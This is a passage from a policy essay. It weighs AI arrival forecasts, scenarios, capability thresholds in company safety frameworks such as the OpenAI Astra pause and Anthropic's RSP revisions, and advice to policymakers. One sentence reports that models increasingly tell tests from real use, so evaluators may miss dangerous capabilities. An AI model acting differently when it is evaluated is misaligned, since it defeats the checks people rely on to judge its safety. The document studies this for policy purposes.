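The trend may also change before the warning comes. Bengio and colleagues extrapolated that agents would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. But by late 2026, models were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If the doubling time fell to four months, the warning would shrink from two and a half years to about 18 months. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that they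 have started to publish updates between yearly reports because the field moves so fast.

AI is also harder to measure than sea level. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability before release. A skill can also appear suddenly while overall performance improves steadily. And the companies that build AI have a stake in what the measurements show.

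### Scenarios instead of a date

Working with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Bengio and colleagues developed four scenarios for 2030 rather than a single forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. In these scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. They call all four plausible but give none a probability, and they find "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". They recommend no specific policies but conclude that governments need contingency plans for several scenarios.

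This avoids the false precision of a single date, and a government can still use the break-even test. Ministers can ask how likely acceleration would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. If the answer is 2%, they may be able to agree without settling on a forecast. If it is 30%, the word "plausible" won't help them much, because one minister may take it to mean 5% and another 50%. In that case experts' probabilities, though inconsistent, contain information that the scenarios leave out.

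In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) combined scenarios with probabilities. They surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Each respondent gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast the US economy in each case. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance. Assuming rapid progress, economists forecast that by 2050 the economy would be growing by 3.5% a year and that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work, down from 62% now.

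Separating the two questions lets a government keep the forecasts of economic effects and change the probabilities. Karger and colleagues report that, with rapid progress, experts would expect AI to lead to the loss of around 10 million jobs by 2050. A good plan would be able to expand to cover 10 million people, and the planner could use the probability of rapid progress to decide how much to spend on that in advance. This would be better than multiplying the job losses by the probability and budgeting for the result, because the result (3 million lost jobs at a 30% chance, or 5 million at 50%) doesn't describe what would happen if progress were rapid.

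Karger and colleagues also asked how six policies would change growth and employment, both overall and if AI progressed rapidly. A government needs such forecasts to choose between policies, and an arrival date doesn't provide them. Different dates may not be the main reason experts disagree about some measures. Karger and colleagues found that experts differed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about the effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

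That finding suggests that governments may gain more from studying the effects of AI than from refining forecasts of when it will arrive. But it doesn't show that dates hardly matter, because the scenarios only describe progress up to 2030, while the forecasts extend to 2050. Two economists could both assume rapid progress by 2030 but expect very different progress over the following 20 years, and the analysis would count the resulting difference between their forecasts as disagreement about economic effects. The forecasts also can't simply be moved to another date, because if the same AI systems arrived in 2047 instead of 2030, the economy would have had only three years to adjust by 2050.

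### Acting when AI reaches a threshold

Companies and governments can also tie their actions to what AI can do, as the Thames plan ties some decisions to sea level. Under an if-then commitment, a company promises to introduce specified safeguards if tests find that a model has a certain dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of which rely on such commitments. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a capability is "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ways to cause severe harm. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt development until its safeguards meet a set standard.

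OpenAI had to apply this rule in August 2026. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model and was pausing work on it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and described plans to secure OpenAI's research environments and monitor its models' reasoning more widely. On 4 September, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released the model.

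OpenAI didn't need a date for HLMI to make these decisions, and it responded before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But only about four weeks passed between the reported pause and the release. A company can improve its own security in that time, but a government that had made no preparations could do very little.

Governments have used capability tests too. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the US government asked OpenAI to give only trusted partners early access to GPT-5.6 while the government assessed what the model could do. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models over concerns about their cyber capabilities.

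Anthropic (2026) had used thresholds since 2023 and found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. The results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. It introduced stronger safeguards as a precaution, though it says its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

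A company may also avoid declaring that it has reached a threshold if the consequences are expensive. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for revising its policy in February 2026. The company also argued that it would fall behind if it stopped to add safeguards and its competitors did not. It therefore dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, and turned some of its stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund regret the loss of the pause commitment but prefer honesty about it to a promise that the company would probably break. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). A threshold that a company can rewrite this easily is a weak substitute for a forecast, so governments that rely on thresholds should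 have independent evaluators run the tests and should control any changes themselves.

### The costs of waiting and of acting early

Waiting for a threshold is dangerous if the warning comes late or not at all. According to the July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. If no warning comes, the government in the earlier example loses the full $10 billion as well as the $1 billion it spent on preparation.

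False alarms are expensive too. Suppose that a false alarm leads the government to spend the $4.5 billion in 10% of the cases in which HLMI isn't coming within 20 years. Preparing is then the best option at both 30% and 50% only if a genuine warning comes at least 80% of the time, instead of 61%. If false alarms occur in 20% of those cases, the figure rises to 99%. Lowering a test's threshold makes it more sensitive but usually produces more false alarms, so a government can't improve its position that way alone.

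If the government acts early instead, it may spend $4.5 billion on a danger that doesn't arise for decades. It may also choose the wrong measure, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too soon can entrench policies that don't work. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it wrote its first policy in 2023. It left the safeguards for its most advanced future models largely undefined because it didn't know what those models would be like. By 2026, it considered specifying safeguards far in advance too rigid.

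The harm from acting too early depends on how easily the government can change course. Training inspectors, improving tests and drafting emergency powers are relatively cheap and would be useful under many arrival dates. A permanent ban or a large new agency would be harder to reverse. It makes sense to take the cheap, flexible measures now, even if only the fixed-probability answers turn out to be right, and to require stronger evidence before taking the others.

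Some measures take so long that no threshold can replace a forecast. If a country needs 15 years to reform its pension system but expects only three years' warning of HLMI, it would have to start about 12 years before the warning to finish in time, so it has to use the conflicting dates to decide whether to start. Thresholds are more useful for measures that take months, such as restricting access to a model. For those, the government needs a forecast of only the next year or two, and forecasters can at least learn from experience how accurate they are over that period.

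### What to tell policymakers

Since the experts' answers will continue to affect some decisions, anyone who reports them to policymakers should show where the dates come from. At a minimum, a report should give the question format, the spread of answers, the pooling rule and the result under each format. For HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI, the main facts fit in a short table.

| What to disclose | HLMI in the 2023 survey |
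|---|---|
| Event | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Condition | Science continues without major disruption |
| 50% date, fixed-probability format | About 2040 |
| 50% date, fixed-year format | About 2057 |
| 50% date, pooled | 2047, from the mean of individual fitted curves across both formats |
| Spread of answers (fixed-year format) | Chance within 20 years: 4% at the 15th percentile, 75% at the 85th |
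| Closely related question | 50% date for FAOL: 2116 |
| When researchers answered | October 2023 |

The spread should show how much people disagree, which a confidence band around the average does not. The survey date matters because AI has changed so much since 2023 and "within 20 years" meant by 2043 to the people who answered then. The condition matters even more for LEAP's AGI date.

An adviser who recommends a measure should also give its break-even probability and say whether the recommendation would change under the other format. If the break-even probability is 10%, one sentence would be enough, because both formats support the measure. If it is 45%, the adviser should explain which rule she used to choose between the formats and make clear to the minister that a different reasonable rule would have led to the opposite advice.

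Articles about a survey often leave out such details, though, as Adamczewski found with the FAOL dates. The headline should therefore include the most important one, which is that AI researchers' answers in 2023 implied an even chance of HLMI by about 2040 or about 2057, depending on how the surveyors asked.
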